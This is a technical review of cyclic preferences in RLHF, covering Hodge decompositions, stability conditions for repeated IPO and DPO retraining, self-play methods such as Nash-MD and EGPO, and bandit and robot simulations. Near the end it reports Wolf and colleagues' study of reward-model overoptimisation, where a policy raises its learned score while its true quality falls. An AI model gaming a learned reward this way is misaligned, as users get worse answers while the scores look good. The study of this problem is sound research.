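With three equally weighted comparisons, the cyclic part takes one line of arithmetic. Add the log-odds around the loop, as Dong and colleagues do, and divide by three. Suppose A beats B 80 per cent of the time, B beats C 80 per cent and C beats A 60 per cent:

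| Comparison | Log-odds | Ranking part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1.386 | 0.327 | 1.059 |
| B over C | 1.386 | 0.327 | 1.059 |
| C over A | 0.405 | −0.654 | 1.059 |

The ranking part puts A first, B second and C third. The squares of the ranking and cyclic parts add up to the squares of the log-odds, and the cyclic part makes up 84 per cent of that total.

If we reverse the last preference so that A beats C 60 per cent of the time, the cycle disappears and the preferences fit the ranking A, B, C. The cyclic share is still 47 per cent because A's win over C is weaker than the other two wins imply. *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (2026) gives the general rule that preferences become intransitive when the cyclic part dominates the ranking part, so a nonzero cyclic part is not enough.

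Sampling noise nearly always makes preference data look at least slightly cyclic, so any estimate of the cyclic part needs a margin of error. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa, 2026) presents a model that provides one. The model splits each pair's log-odds into a ranking part, a cyclic part and, optionally, a part explained by known attributes of the pair. Its prior pulls the cyclic part towards zero unless the data strongly support it. The model also gives a probability that some overall ranking is compatible with all the pairwise preferences.

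When the model was fitted to fights among ten canaries, the cyclic share was about 43 per cent, and every sample from the fitted model was intransitive. This was partly because males generally dominated females, but females tended to dominate their own mates. Among nine guanacos, the model gave a 63 per cent probability that a ranking existed, which is weak evidence either way. The canary data had about 240 fights per pair and the guanaco data about 14, so a preference dataset with one vote per pair provides far less evidence than either.

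Researchers disagree about whether the cyclic part is usually intrinsic to the data or noise. Jiang and colleagues argue that it is intrinsic to real ranking data, though perhaps confined to closely ranked items. For example, people might agree that they prefer caviar and truffles to hamburgers and hot dogs without agreeing on an order within either group. In *HodgeRank with Information Maximization for Crowdsourced Pairwise Ranking Aggregation*, Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2017) say that the cyclic part of crowdsourced comparisons is mainly noise and outliers, but they assume this to detect bad votes and don't measure it.

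The best evidence that cycles are real comes from repeated comparisons, as with the language models and the canaries, and from May's seventeen students. The low cycle rates for AI judges and Birnbaum and Schmidt's results suggest that cycles are noise. In ordinary preference data with one vote per pair, noise could explain most of the cycles. Real cycles seem most likely when options are close or involve a trade-off, as with jokes and moral dilemmas, and less likely when a correct answer is compared with a wrong one.

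### Removing cycles before training

If cycles are mostly errors, deleting them should give a policy better feedback. *Taming the Judge* tried this during reinforcement learning. For each prompt, the policy wrote several answers and Qwen3-32B compared every pair. The method then deleted the fewest comparisons needed to break all the cycles, and rewarded each answer with its wins minus its losses in the comparisons that remained. The baseline used each answer's raw win rate.

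On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, removal raised a 14-billion-parameter model's score from 51.4 to 52.7. It raised the score of an 8-billion-parameter model, trained with a different algorithm, from 51.8 to 52.3. Both models had started at 49.0. On a writing benchmark, the larger model's score barely changed and the smaller model did slightly worse.

The gain probably did not come from removing cycles. Of the four judge prompts, the one with the most cycles and the one with the fewest both gained 0.6 points, while the other two gained 1.1 and 1.5. Deleting cyclic comparisons at random, rather than finding the smallest set to delete, added only 0.4 points to a baseline of 51.2.

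Removal also causes a problem when three answers form a lone cycle. Each answer has one win and one loss, so raw win rates already give all three the same reward. Deleting any one comparison breaks the cycle and changes the rewards to 1, 0 and −1, in an order that depends on which comparison was deleted. If the cycle reflected real preferences, deletion replaces a fair tie with an arbitrary ranking.

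*Taming the Judge* also claims that removal makes training more stable. But each published score is the peak over all training steps in two runs, and a peak can't show whether the policy settled or kept returning to earlier behaviour.

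## When does repeated retraining make a policy cycle, and what stops it?

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 80 per cent of the time, and a policy currently answers A half the time and B and C a quarter each. If developers collect their next comparisons from this policy, training proceeds as follows:

1. A turns up as an opponent more often than B or C.
2. C beats A, so C now has the best record. It wins 57.5 per cent of its comparisons, while A wins 50 per cent and B 42.5.
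3. Training makes C more common.
4. Once C is common, B has the best record, because B beats C. Training then favours B, and after that A again.

With repeated retraining, the policy's favourite answer can change from A to C to B and back to A, as each answer is replaced by the one that beats it. Training once on a fixed reward can't cause this cycle, because the scores never change. If each round of retraining moves the policy only a little, the cycle can shrink until the policy settles towards an even mixture of the three answers, which is the minimax winner.

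### A model of the feedback

Chen and colleagues model this with identity preference optimisation (IPO), which trains the policy directly to win as many comparisons as possible against a given mix of opponents, minus a KL penalty. With unlimited data and perfect training, each round gives

log π_new(y) = α · log π(y) + (1 − α) · log π_ref(y) + β · W(y) + constant.

W(y) is the average win rate of answer y. A share λ of its opponents (the on-policy share) comes from the current policy, and the rest come from a fixed source, such as an old model. The first two terms together make up the round's reference policy, and α is the reference refresh. β is the update strength, and the constant makes the probabilities add up to one.

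Take the 80 per cent cycle, so that the cycle margin *a* is 0.3, and let α = 0.9, β = 3 and λ = 1, with an original reference that gives each answer one third. Applying the rule twelve times to the policy above gives:

| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 4 | 25% | 23% | 52% |
| 8 | 21% | 54% | 25% |
| 12 | 55% | 26% | 19% |

The policy returns to A, giving it a slightly larger share than at the start. If the rounds continue, the swings grow until the favourite peaks at roughly two thirds, and then they repeat at that size.

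### When the balanced policy is unstable

When the cycle is symmetric and both the reference and the fixed source are uniform, the policy that gives each answer probability one third is a fixed point of this rule, because every answer wins half its comparisons. The long-run behavior depends on whether a small deviation from this policy grows or shrinks.

Two things happen to a deviation in one round. The reference carries over a fraction α of it in the same direction. The win rates push at right angles to it, because the answer that gains is the one that beats the favourite, not the favourite itself. For a small deviation the size of this push is *a*βλ/√3. One round therefore multiplies the deviation by the complex number

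α ± i · *a*βλ/√3,

where the real part stretches or shrinks the deviation and the imaginary part rotates it. By Pythagoras, the size of this number is √(α² + *a*²β²λ²/3). Chen and colleagues' instability condition says that the size is greater than one:

α² + *a*²β²λ²/3 > 1.

Under this condition, a policy that starts close to the balanced one, but not exactly on it, circles around it and never settles there.

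The multiplier also determines the period. Each round turns the deviation through an angle whose tangent is *a*βλ/(√3·α), so the period in rounds is 360 degrees divided by that angle. With *a* = 0.3, α = 0.9 and βλ = 3, the multiplier is about 0.9 ± 0.52i. Each round then enlarges the deviation by about 4 per cent and turns it by 30 degrees, so a full turn takes 12 rounds.

This calculation is valid only near the balanced policy. Larger swings take longer to complete a cycle, because a change in log-probability moves the shares less when one answer already dominates. In the example above, the period lengthens to about 14 rounds once the swings reach their full size. A round means collecting a batch of comparisons and training on it to completion, not one step of the optimiser. Llama 2's 14 stages of data collection would therefore cover only about one period, even if every stage met the model's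 assumptions.

Chen and colleagues also give a condition that guarantees convergence from any starting policy:

α + (βλ/2) · ‖P − ½‖ < 1.

P − ½ is the table of win probabilities with one half subtracted from each entry, and ‖P − ½‖ is the largest factor by which this table can stretch a vector. For a symmetric three-way cycle, this factor equals √3·*a*. At *a* = 0.3 and α = 0.9, the condition guarantees convergence for βλ below about 0.385, but the balanced policy becomes unstable only above about 2.52.

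Between those two values, a policy that starts near the balanced one spirals in towards it, but neither result shows what happens to a policy that starts far away. At βλ = 1, for example, a small deviation shrinks by about 94 per cent over one full turn, which takes 33 rounds. A developer who saw only the first half of that turn could easily mistake the spiral for lasting oscillation.

The next table gives both limits for the 80 per cent cycle at several values of α. The last column gives the period when βλ is at the threshold of instability.

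| Reference refresh α | Convergence guaranteed if βλ is below | Balanced policy unstable if βλ is above | Period at that edge (rounds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.85 | 5.77 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1.92 | 5.00 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 0.385 | 2.52 | 14 |
| 0.99 | 0.038 | 0.81 | 44 |
| 1 | never | 0 | – |

If the reference fully follows the policy (α = 1), any on-policy feedback makes the balanced policy unstable. Both limits are inversely proportional to the cycle margin. At α = 0.9, the three annotators' two-to-one cycle, which has a margin of 1/6, makes the balanced policy unstable when βλ reaches about 4.5. For a 55 per cent cycle, βλ must reach about 15.

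The guarantee is very conservative. Chen and colleagues describe ‖P − ½‖ as measuring the part of the preferences that can cause cycling, but with three answers it depends only on the sizes of the three margins. A consistent ranking with the same margin sizes gives the same value, although it produces no cycle. The general version also weakens as the number of answers grows, because it replaces the norm with (K − 1)/2 for K answers. At α = 0.9 with 1,000 possible answers, it requires βλ to be below 0.0004. A language model can give far more than 1,000 answers, so the guarantee is of little use for real training unless people are indifferent between nearly all pairs.

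### Does this apply to reward models?

IPO works directly on win probabilities, so it skips the step central to this report's question, fitting one score per answer. Chen and colleagues therefore repeat the analysis for DPO, which assumes the Bradley–Terry model. They replace the win rates W(y) with the Bradley–Terry scores that best fit the current mix of comparisons.

The DPO result also applies to the standard pipeline in an ideal case, where developers fit a new reward model to each round's comparisons and then train the policy all the way to the optimum. The new policy is then proportional to the reference policy times exp(*r*/τ), which is the DPO update with β = 1/τ.

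The condition for instability becomes

α² + 16*a*²β²λ²/3 ≥ 1.

The 16 comes from the logistic function. Near an even split, a 0.01 increase in win rate corresponds to an increase of about 0.04 in the Bradley–Terry score, so the scores magnify small differences in win rate about fourfold. For the 80 per cent cycle at α = 0.9, the balanced policy is now unstable above a βλ of about 0.63 instead of 2.52.

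These thresholds are not extreme values of the KL weight, τ. With a completely fixed reference and only on-policy comparisons, an 80 per cent cycle is unstable at any τ below about 0.69, and a 55 per cent cycle at any τ below about 0.115. Although a single scalar reward can't represent a cycle, the policy can still cycle when it is trained on a sequence of rewards, each fitted to the latest policy's answers.

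Real pipelines probably fall well short of this. Developers usually stop training long before the policy reaches the optimum, which lowers the effective β. They also tend to pool new comparisons with old ones, which lowers λ. A real reward model also uses the same weights to score thousands of prompts, whereas this analysis gives each prompt its own scores.

DPO is also guaranteed to converge, but under a much stricter condition, that α + βλ/(m²s) is less than one. Here m is the lowest probability that the fixed source guarantees for any answer after mixing, and s is the slope of the logistic function at the largest gap between scores, which is at most 1/4. With three equally likely answers, α = 0.9 and half the data on-policy, βλ would have to be below 0.0007. With fully on-policy data, m is zero and the guarantee no longer applies. The theory doesn't settle what happens between 0.0007 and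 0.63, where nearly all practical settings fall.

### Simulations with HelpSteer ratings

Chen and colleagues tested their model on preferences built from HelpSteer, an NVIDIA dataset in which people rate language-model responses for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They simulated the policy as a list of four probabilities, which a program updates with the formula above, and did not train a language model.

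Each set of preferences compares four responses to the same prompt in pairs, with one of the five attributes drawn at random for each pair. The response rated higher on that attribute wins with a probability equal to the logistic function of the difference in ratings, which is 73 per cent for a one-point difference and 88 per cent for two points. Because different pairs use different attributes, the six comparisons can contradict each other.

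Only 118 of 7,497 prompts (1.6 per cent) produced a cycle, even though the construction makes cycles more likely. Another 4,924 were strongly transitive, a stricter condition than having no cycle and the one Chawla and colleagues tested in language models. Chen and colleagues dropped the rest. Because the win probabilities come from ratings rather than people's comparisons, every preference in these cycles holds at least 73 per cent of the time. The simulations therefore don't test the weak cycles that seem more likely in ordinary data.

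Each simulation started from a uniform policy and ran for 3,000 rounds. To measure cycling, Chen and colleagues discarded the early rounds and computed the variance of each answer's probability over the rest. This variance is zero if the policy settles. On average across the 118 cyclic cases, it rose with both α and βλ, though individual cases differed widely at the higher settings.

The paper also shows the policies themselves for one of these cases. They settled when α was 0.45 but oscillated when α rose to 0.9 or when βλ rose to 8. The paper gives βλ as 0.4 for the α = 0.9 run, but this is probably a misprint for 4.0, because at 0.4 the update rule shrinks deviations by roughly a tenth each round.

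In the DPO simulations, β and λ again increased cycling, but α made little difference on average. The instability condition doesn't predict this, since a higher α should bring the policy closer to instability in DPO too. The condition applies only near a balanced policy in a symmetric cycle, whereas the HelpSteer cases have four answers and mostly uneven margins.

Chen and colleagues also replaced the exact win probabilities with the results of five simulated votes per pair. The policies still oscillated, but different runs drifted out of phase, so their average swung less than any single run. They drew these votes once and kept them for all 3,000 rounds. Real retraining would collect new votes each round, and the new errors could keep pushing a policy away from balance even at settings where its swings would otherwise die out.

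### Strongly transitive preferences cause collapse instead

When preferences are strongly transitive, the same feedback pushes the policy towards a single answer. Suppose there are only two answers and A beats B 80 per cent of the time. A's win rate is then 0.3 above B's against any mix of the two. With β = 1, one round raises A's share from 50 to 57 per cent.

The effect of further rounds depends on the reference. If α = 0, every round starts again from the same reference and A stays at 57 per cent. If α = 0.9, each round keeps most of the previous gain, and the total effect grows to ten times that of a single round, which puts A at about 95 per cent. If α = 1, the gains add up without limit, and A passes 99 per cent after 16 rounds.

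Chen and colleagues call this entropy collapse. Entropy measures how widely a policy spreads its probability across answers, and it is zero when the policy always gives the same answer. They prove that at α = 1 the policy converges to the top-ranked answer and that, after some point, its entropy falls every round. At lower α the policy doesn't fully converge to that answer, but strong enough updates bring it arbitrarily close.

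They consider collapse even more worrying than oscillation. Whether they are right seems to depend on the preferences. If nearly everyone prefers A, developers want a policy that always answers A, and that policy is also the minimax winner. But with α = 1, the policy would end up always answering A even if only 51 per cent of people preferred it.

Chen and colleagues also say that more on-policy sampling increases collapse, but the evidence for this is weaker. λ has no effect in the two-answer example because A's advantage is the same against every opponent. When they varied β and λ separately in the HelpSteer simulations, a higher λ slightly raised the final entropy. A high α and a large β clearly promote collapse. They also promote cycling, and which of the two occurs depends on whether the preferences contain a cycle.

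### Weakening the feedback

The simplest way to stop cycling is to change α, β or λ, but each of these has a limit or a cost.

A fixed reference (α = 0) keeps pulling the policy back to the same place, but the table above shows that this isn't enough by itself to stop the cycling if the updates are strong. With an 80 per cent cycle and IPO, the policy still cycles when βλ exceeds 5.77, and its most likely response changes so fast that a full cycle takes about four rounds.

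A fixed reference also affects where the policy settles. Suppose the reference gives A 70 per cent, B 20 and C 10, with β = 3 and λ = 1. The convergence condition holds and training is stable, but the policy settles at about 70, 13 and 17 per cent, far from the minimax winner. A policy that always answered C would beat it 67 per cent of the time.

Off-policy data weakens the link between the policy and its next set of opponents. β and λ appear in the stability conditions only as a product, so halving the on-policy share helps as much as halving the update strength. In the 12-round example, reducing λ from 1 to 0.8 brings βλ down to 2.4, just under the threshold. A small deviation then takes about 80 rounds to halve, so a developer who watched 50 rounds would see little sign that the change had worked.

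Using no on-policy data removes the feedback, but the policy can still settle on a bad answer. Suppose the fixed source answers mostly A and the reference follows the policy completely (α = 1). C then has the best record in every round, so the policy moves towards always answering C, even though B beats C 80 per cent of the time.

Smaller steps can stop the cycling without changing the policy's fixed point. The fixed point depends on α and β only through the ratio β/(1 − α), so halving both β and 1 − α leaves it unchanged. In the 12-round example, this gives β = 1.5 and α = 0.95, and a small deviation then shrinks by about 1.5 per cent a round instead of growing by about 4 per cent. A reference that follows the policy closely therefore doesn't cause cycling if the updates are small enough and α stays below 1. Smaller updates do require more rounds of training.

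### Averaging over rounds

In the twelve rounds after the start of the example above, the policy averages 33 per cent A, 34 per cent B and 33 per cent C. The individual policies circle the minimax winner, and their average is almost equal to it.

A large family of methods for solving games has this property. *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses one of these methods. In each round, it multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(η · the answer's win rate against the current policy), where η is the step size. This is Chen and colleagues' rule with α = λ = 1 and β = η, so in a symmetric cycle the balanced policy is unstable at any step size. This instability doesn't contradict Wu and colleagues' claim of convergence, which covers only the average over rounds.

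Their method nevertheless raised the win rate of Mistral-7B-Instruct against GPT-4 Turbo by more than 11 percentage points, to 28.5 per cent, on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of instructions. This doesn't show that the policy had settled, since cycling can't be detected from one checkpoint's benchmark score. Most of the preferences may have contained no cycle, or training may have stopped too early for a policy cycle to appear.

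The guarantee for averages requires a suitable step size, and convergence is fairly slow. Getting within ε of the minimax winner takes on the order of 1/ε² rounds, so ten times the accuracy takes about a hundred times as many rounds. The average is also awkward to deploy because it requires keeping every checkpoint and choosing one at random for each answer. Munos and colleagues point out that storing so many language models takes too much memory.

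A substitute that needs fewer resources is to average the checkpoints' weights into a single network. Munos and colleagues describe this only as an approximation to mixing the checkpoints' answers. They tried it on a summarisation task, using a method that trains the policy against a running average of its past weights, with the large language model PaLM 2 as the judge. The judge preferred the averaged policy to the final one 66 per cent of the time with a slower-moving average, but only 48 per cent of the time with a faster-moving one. Averaging weights may help, but the guarantee for averaged policies doesn't cover it.

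### Methods whose final policy converges

Ideally, the last checkpoint would be close to the equilibrium, so developers could discard the others. Several methods guarantee this for a modified game, in which a KL penalty discourages both players from moving away from a fixed reference. This game has exactly one equilibrium, which differs from a minimax winner of the original preferences but approaches one as the KL weight τ goes to zero.

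Munos and colleagues' method, Nash-MD, changes the opponent. Instead of playing against itself, the policy plays against a blend of itself and the reference, and it takes its next step from that same blend. The step size also gets smaller over time. They prove that after T rounds the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the final policy is at most

8 / (τ²(T + 1)).

With τ = 0.1, bringing this bound down to 0.1 takes about 8,000 rounds. The theorem covers tabular policies, which have a separate adjustable probability for every answer to every prompt, and assumes the win probabilities are known exactly. If the step size stays constant, the proof guarantees convergence only to within a distance that depends on the step size.

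Nash-MD uses a pairwise preference model. Unlike a reward model, a perfect pairwise model estimates the same probabilities regardless of where the answers came from, so developers can keep it from round to round and add new data. But a pairwise model does not stop cycling by itself. Wu and colleagues' method also uses one, and its individual policies are still not guaranteed to settle.

On the summarisation task, Munos and colleagues found that the blend with one eighth of the weight on the reference beat pure self-play 59 per cent of the time and a policy trained only against the initial model 84 per cent of the time. These comparisons are between finished models, so the better results could have causes other than reduced cycling.

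*Extragradient* methods use a trial step. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, apply this idea to language models. Each round has two parts:

1. From the current policy, take a trial step using win rates against the current policy.
2. Go back to the current policy and take the real step, using win rates against the trial policy.

The trial policy shows which answer is about to become common, so the real step can adjust for it in advance. With the α and β of the 12-round example, an ordinary update makes a small deviation about 4 per cent larger each round. By the same calculation, the extragradient update makes it about 22 per cent smaller. Near the balanced policy, the extragradient update converges even at α = 1 if the steps aren't too large. It needs two sets of win rates per round, and therefore roughly twice as much data.

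Zhou and colleagues prove that with exact win rates and a small enough step size η, the distance to the equilibrium of the penalised game is multiplied by at most 1 − ητ each round. In the long run, this is much faster than the rate guaranteed for Nash-MD. With noisy win rates, the policy converges at the same rate to a neighbourhood of the equilibrium, whose size grows with the variance of the noise. With exact win rates and a small enough τ, the final policy comes within any chosen distance ε of a minimax winner of the original game, in a number of rounds roughly proportional to 1/ε.

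The guaranteed convergence slows as the number of possible answers, K, grows, because the step size can be at most 1/(τ + 2K + 1). With three answers and τ = 0.1, the guaranteed bound on the distance halves about every 49 rounds. With a million answers, each halving would take about 14 million rounds. Like Nash-MD's theorem, this one also assumes tabular policies, which Zhou and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

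In small simulations that met the assumptions, EGPO converged at the steady rate the theorem predicts, while Nash-MD with a constant step size levelled off further from the equilibrium. When the KL penalty was large, ordinary self-play converged about as well as EGPO. This is consistent with the idea that a strong pull towards a fixed reference is enough to stop the rotation.

Zhou and colleagues then trained Gemma-2-2b-it, a two-billion-parameter language model, on safety-related prompts, with a second copy of Gemma as the judge. They ran each method for ten epochs and selected each method's two checkpoints that did best against the reference policy. EGPO's checkpoints beat the reference about 77 per cent of the time, compared with 53 to 56 per cent for Nash-MD and 56 to 58 per cent for online mirror descent, a form of ordinary self-play.

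Choosing the best two checkpoints hides whether the policy was still changing, and the same judge provided both the training signal and the test results. It is also unclear whether the judge's preferences contained a cycle. Zhou and colleagues call them non-transitive because a rival method, magnetic preference optimization (MPO), beat Nash-MD head to head but had a lower win rate against the reference. All three results are consistent with ranking MPO first, Nash-MD second and the reference last, so they violate the Bradley–Terry model without forming a cycle.

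## What happened when reward models were trained on cyclic preferences?

In the most direct test, which involved no language model, Swamy and colleagues trained policies to choose among three options using cyclic preferences. One method used a Bradley–Terry reward model that they kept updating as the policy changed, and the other used self-play, which needs no reward model. The reward-model policy typically settled on a single option far from the minimax winner, while self-play came very close to it.

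### Three options, three populations

The task is a three-armed bandit, so each episode is a single choice among A, B and C. The preferences come from three simulated groups of people, each with an opinion about only one pair of options and indifferent about the others. Suppose 20 per cent of people prefer A to B, 50 per cent prefer B to C and 30 per cent prefer C to A. Then A beats B 60 per cent of the time, B beats C 75 per cent and C beats A 65 per cent. The minimax winner assigns probabilities of 50 per cent to A, 30 to B and 20 to C, so each option's probability equals the fraction of people who have no opinion about it. With three equal groups, each option beats the next in the cycle two thirds of the time, as it did for the three annotators.

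Swamy and colleagues describe each group's preferences as transitive. That is true of the strict preferences, but no set of scores can also reproduce the ties. If a group prefers B to C and is indifferent between A and each of them, A's score would have to equal both B's and C's, but B's must be higher than C's.

Both methods trained the same small network with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how far each update moves the policy. They differed in where the reward came from:

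- With the reward model, each choice earned its current score. The reward model trained on a batch of 64 comparisons after every 16 policy updates.
- With self-play, each choice earned its average result against the previous 1,000 choices, counting a win as 1 and a loss as −1.

Swamy and colleagues ran both for 50 million steps with several sets of group sizes, and recorded how often the policy chose each option over all of training. They write in the text that the reward-model policy "typically" converged to one option, but in a figure caption they write "always". When the groups are equal in size, one of the other options beats the chosen one two thirds of the time.

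The reward-model result is more informative about cycling because it is averaged over all of training. A policy that cycled evenly would average about one third on each option, so an average close to one option means the policy stayed there for most of the run, unless a full cycle takes much longer than 50 million steps. The self-play average is less informative because it would be the same whether the policy settled on the minimax winner or kept circling it. The theorem behind the self-play method also covers only the average.

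The comparison was uneven in some respects. Self-play looks up one preference per episode for each choice in the queue, which comes to 50 billion here if each step is one episode. The reward model had to learn the same preferences from small batches. Each bandit episode is also a single choice with no way to decline, so the experiment couldn't have produced avoidance or a loop within an episode.

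### A simulated robot that circled over training

Swamy and colleagues also tried self-play on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot that walks on a flat plane. The preference depends only on the robot's position at the end of the episode. Direction from the centre accounts for 70 per cent of it, and on this part a trajectory loses to any other that ends up to 45 degrees ahead of it round the circle. Eight 45-degree steps make a full turn, so the preferences are cyclic and no direction is best. Distance from the centre accounts for the other 30 per cent, and farther is better up to a radius of 10. They added the distance part because a small step near the centre changes the angle a lot, which made the angle hard to control.

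By symmetry, the minimax winner should end equally often in every direction. Averaged over training, the agent did roughly that, because its end position moved around the circle repeatedly as training went on. This happened in all ten runs. A policy that had settled on a random mixture of directions would have scattered its end positions instead of moving through the directions in order.

The agent keeps moving because each trajectory's reward is its win rate against the agent's 100 most recent trajectories. The best place to finish is therefore always a little further round than where the agent has recently been. This fits the result that self-play without a fixed reference is unstable at any step size.

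The Ant result clearly shows a neural network cycling during training, but a reward model didn't cause this, because the experiment had no reward-model version. The cycling also isn't a loop within an episode. The plots show one end position for every 100,000 training steps, so they aren't evidence that the robot ever walked in a circle.

The cycling also matters when developers choose which policy to keep. The practical version of the algorithm returns the checkpoint that performs best on validation data. In the Ant task, a checkpoint that always ends in one direction is less preferred on direction than one that ends slightly further round. Keeping only one such checkpoint would lose the even spread of directions that the average over checkpoints had.

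### Why did the reward-model policy stop at one option?

Chen and colleagues' theory seems to predict circling or a balanced mixture, rather than a policy stuck at one option. PPO's entropy bonus, a reward for keeping choices random, works like a KL penalty towards a uniform policy. Its weight for the reward-model policy was 0.01. By the instability condition for refitted reward models, a two-to-one cycle with a fixed uniform reference is unstable at any KL weight below about 0.38, so a policy trained to the optimum after each refit should circle. If the updates are small enough, it should settle near the balanced mixture instead. Swamy and colleagues had themselves suggested that a reward model updated often enough on the policy's own choices might find the minimax winner on average.

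The theory and the experiment can both be right because their reward models are trained on different information. Chen and colleagues assume that every answer always has some probability of being compared and that the win probabilities are known exactly, so even an answer that the policy gives once in a trillion times gets an accurate score. In the bandit, the reward model could learn only from options that the policy chose.

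**Early loss of randomness** is the best-supported explanation. Swamy and colleagues found that the policy converged too early, on an arbitrary option, when the entropy bonus was smaller or the reward was updated less often. When they raised the bonus to 0.01, a hundred times its value in self-play, the policy still typically ended at one option.

A rough calculation shows how weak even the larger bonus is. If the policy maximises its average score plus 0.01 times its entropy, a gap of *g* between two scores gives odds of e^(100*g*) to 1:

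| Gap in learned score | Odds between the two options | Expected choices of the lower-scoring option in 50 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.7 to 1 | 13 million |
| 0.1 | 22,000 to 1 | 2,300 |
| 0.3 | 10 trillion to 1 | almost certainly none |

A reward model that fits a two-to-one preference between two options gives them rewards that differ by 0.69. PPO changes the policy gradually and may rescale the rewards, so this number is not an estimate for the actual runs.

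Once the policy always chooses A, the reward model stops learning. Every new comparison is A against A, so the score gap is always zero and the loss has no gradient. If the reward model hasn't yet learned that C beats A, it can't learn it from these comparisons. The policy is then training against a fixed reward, even though the software keeps running updates on the reward model. We don't know whether this happened, because the paper doesn't report how often the policy still sampled the other options late in training.

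Self-play is less exposed to this problem, which may be why it worked with a much smaller entropy bonus. As A becomes more common among the recent choices, C's win rate rises at once, so the policy earns a high reward the next time it picks C, without any model having to learn about C first. The policy still has to try C occasionally. When Swamy and colleagues extend their guarantee to the realistic case where the learner sees only the comparisons it samples, they have the policy choose uniformly at random a small share of the time.

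Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, prove that missing options can be a lasting problem for on-policy training. They study INPO, a self-play method that trains a policy directly on preference pairs. In a case they construct, the policy stays at least a constant distance from the equilibrium for all T rounds, with probability at least 1 − δ, as long as

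4*n*(T + 1) ≤ δ · e^(1/(4τ)),

where *n* is the number of samples per round and τ is the KL weight. At τ = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, this allows about 1.8 billion samples without success. At τ = 0.1, the condition can't be met by even one sample, so the theorem gives no warning there. The support for the bandit explanation is indirect, because INPO has no separate reward model and the case was built to be hard. Nan and colleagues do note the same danger for repeated DPO, which assumes the Bradley–Terry model.

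**Old data** is a weaker explanation. The reward model drew its comparisons from a replay buffer, a store of past behaviour. Pooling old choices with new ones should slow or stop cycling, but it shouldn't hold the policy at one option, because C should get the highest score once A dominates the buffer. Old data would help C get that score by preserving comparisons between A and C after the policy had stopped choosing C. The amount of old data is also unclear. The paper lists a buffer of a million steps for its robot tasks, which used a different algorithm, but gives no size for the bandit.

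**Slow reward updates** can't explain the result on their own either. A delay in correcting the reward after the policy changes should make the swings larger, since the policy keeps moving towards A after C has become the better choice. But if the policy is also losing randomness, sixteen policy updates against the same scores might be enough to eliminate C before the reward model can correct itself. This is a conjecture, though it fits the report that less frequent reward updates led to early convergence.

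Swamy and colleagues say that more frequent reward updates led to "instabilities in the learning process" but don't describe them further. A cycling policy could easily look unstable, so the runs they rejected may have contained the behaviour that the theory predicts. They may equally have been ordinary optimisation failures. Because the published reward-model result comes from a setting chosen to avoid instability, it is poor evidence that refitted reward models never cause cycling.

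A small change to the experiment would separate these explanations. Researchers could require that each option make up at least 1 per cent of the choices sent for comparison. A batch of 64 would then include about 1.3 comparisons between A and C, even if the policy otherwise always chose A. If the policy began to circle or moved to a balanced mixture, lost randomness probably caused the original result. If it stayed at A, something else would have to explain the result, perhaps how the reward model learns.

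### Repeated training of language models

Language models raise the same question on a larger scale, but the closest study of repeated RLHF didn't use cyclic preferences. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, trained a 410-million-parameter model called Pythia through four rounds. Each round had the following steps:

1. The current policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions.
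2. A much larger "gold" reward model, with 7 billion parameters, stood in for human annotators and picked the winners.
3. A new reward model with 70 million parameters trained on the comparisons.
4. PPO trained the policy against the new reward model for 6,000 steps.

They repeated most configurations with eight random seeds and also tried reward models with 160 million parameters. They studied overoptimisation, in which the policy keeps raising its learned score while its gold score stalls or falls. They asked whether repeated training fixes this, only delays it, or leads to a cycle in which the policy finds new flaws each time.

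Repeated training reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. In the first round, gold scores fell below zero once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats from its starting point (nats are the unit of KL divergence when using natural logarithms). After four rounds, policies restarted from the original model kept positive scores even at those distances. The improvements became small after the third round.

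Wolf and colleagues got their best results by training each reward model on all the comparisons collected so far and restarting the policy from the original model every round. In Chen and colleagues' terms, restarting sets the reference refresh to zero, and pooling the comparisons cuts the on-policy share to a quarter by round four. Both choices should also discourage cycling, but the results don't show that they worked for that reason, because more data makes a reward model more accurate whether or not preferences are cyclic.

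Continuing from the latest policy was much riskier. Policies that had overoptimised early did so again in round two, and their average gold score never rose above zero in rounds three and four. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to falling entropy. The failure resembles that of the bandit policy that stopped trying other options, but it happened without any cycle in the preferences. Policies restarted from a blend of the old and new weights improved steadily on average, but the worst seeds did not recover.

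The gold reward model gives each answer one score, so its preferences can't be cyclic. Wolf and colleagues tracked learned and gold scores, the policy's distance from its starting point, and how far the two reward models' score distributions differed. None of these measurements shows whether a policy has returned to earlier behaviour, so they wouldn't have revealed a cycle even if one had occurred. The shrinking overoptimisation suggests that the policy wasn't finding equally damaging flaws every round, though it could have returned to old ones in a milder form.

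*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* comes closer, since it trained preference models on known cycles. But it trained its language-model policies using preference models fitted to a general dataset. The policies went through three rounds of training, with five sampled answers to each prompt. The method weights the ranking part of the preferences more heavily at first and gradually brings in the cyclic part, which has no weight in round one. By round three, the cyclic part has 0.42 times its normal weight and the ranking part has 1.58 times.

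The researchers also reversed this schedule, so that round one used only the cyclic part. After three rounds, the policy's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 38.7 per cent, compared with 40.6 per cent for constant weights and 41.9 per cent for the usual schedule. Starting with the cyclic part seems to have hurt slightly, but that part probably contains some ordinary ranking too, so the policy wasn't trained on a pure cycle. Final benchmark scores also can't show whether a policy cycles.

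A limited search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no run that trained a language-model policy on a known cycle and compared its saved checkpoints to see whether it returned to earlier behaviour, though such a run may exist. The case for cycling in language models therefore rests on theory, Chen and colleagues' simulations with four probabilities, and self-play in the Ant task.

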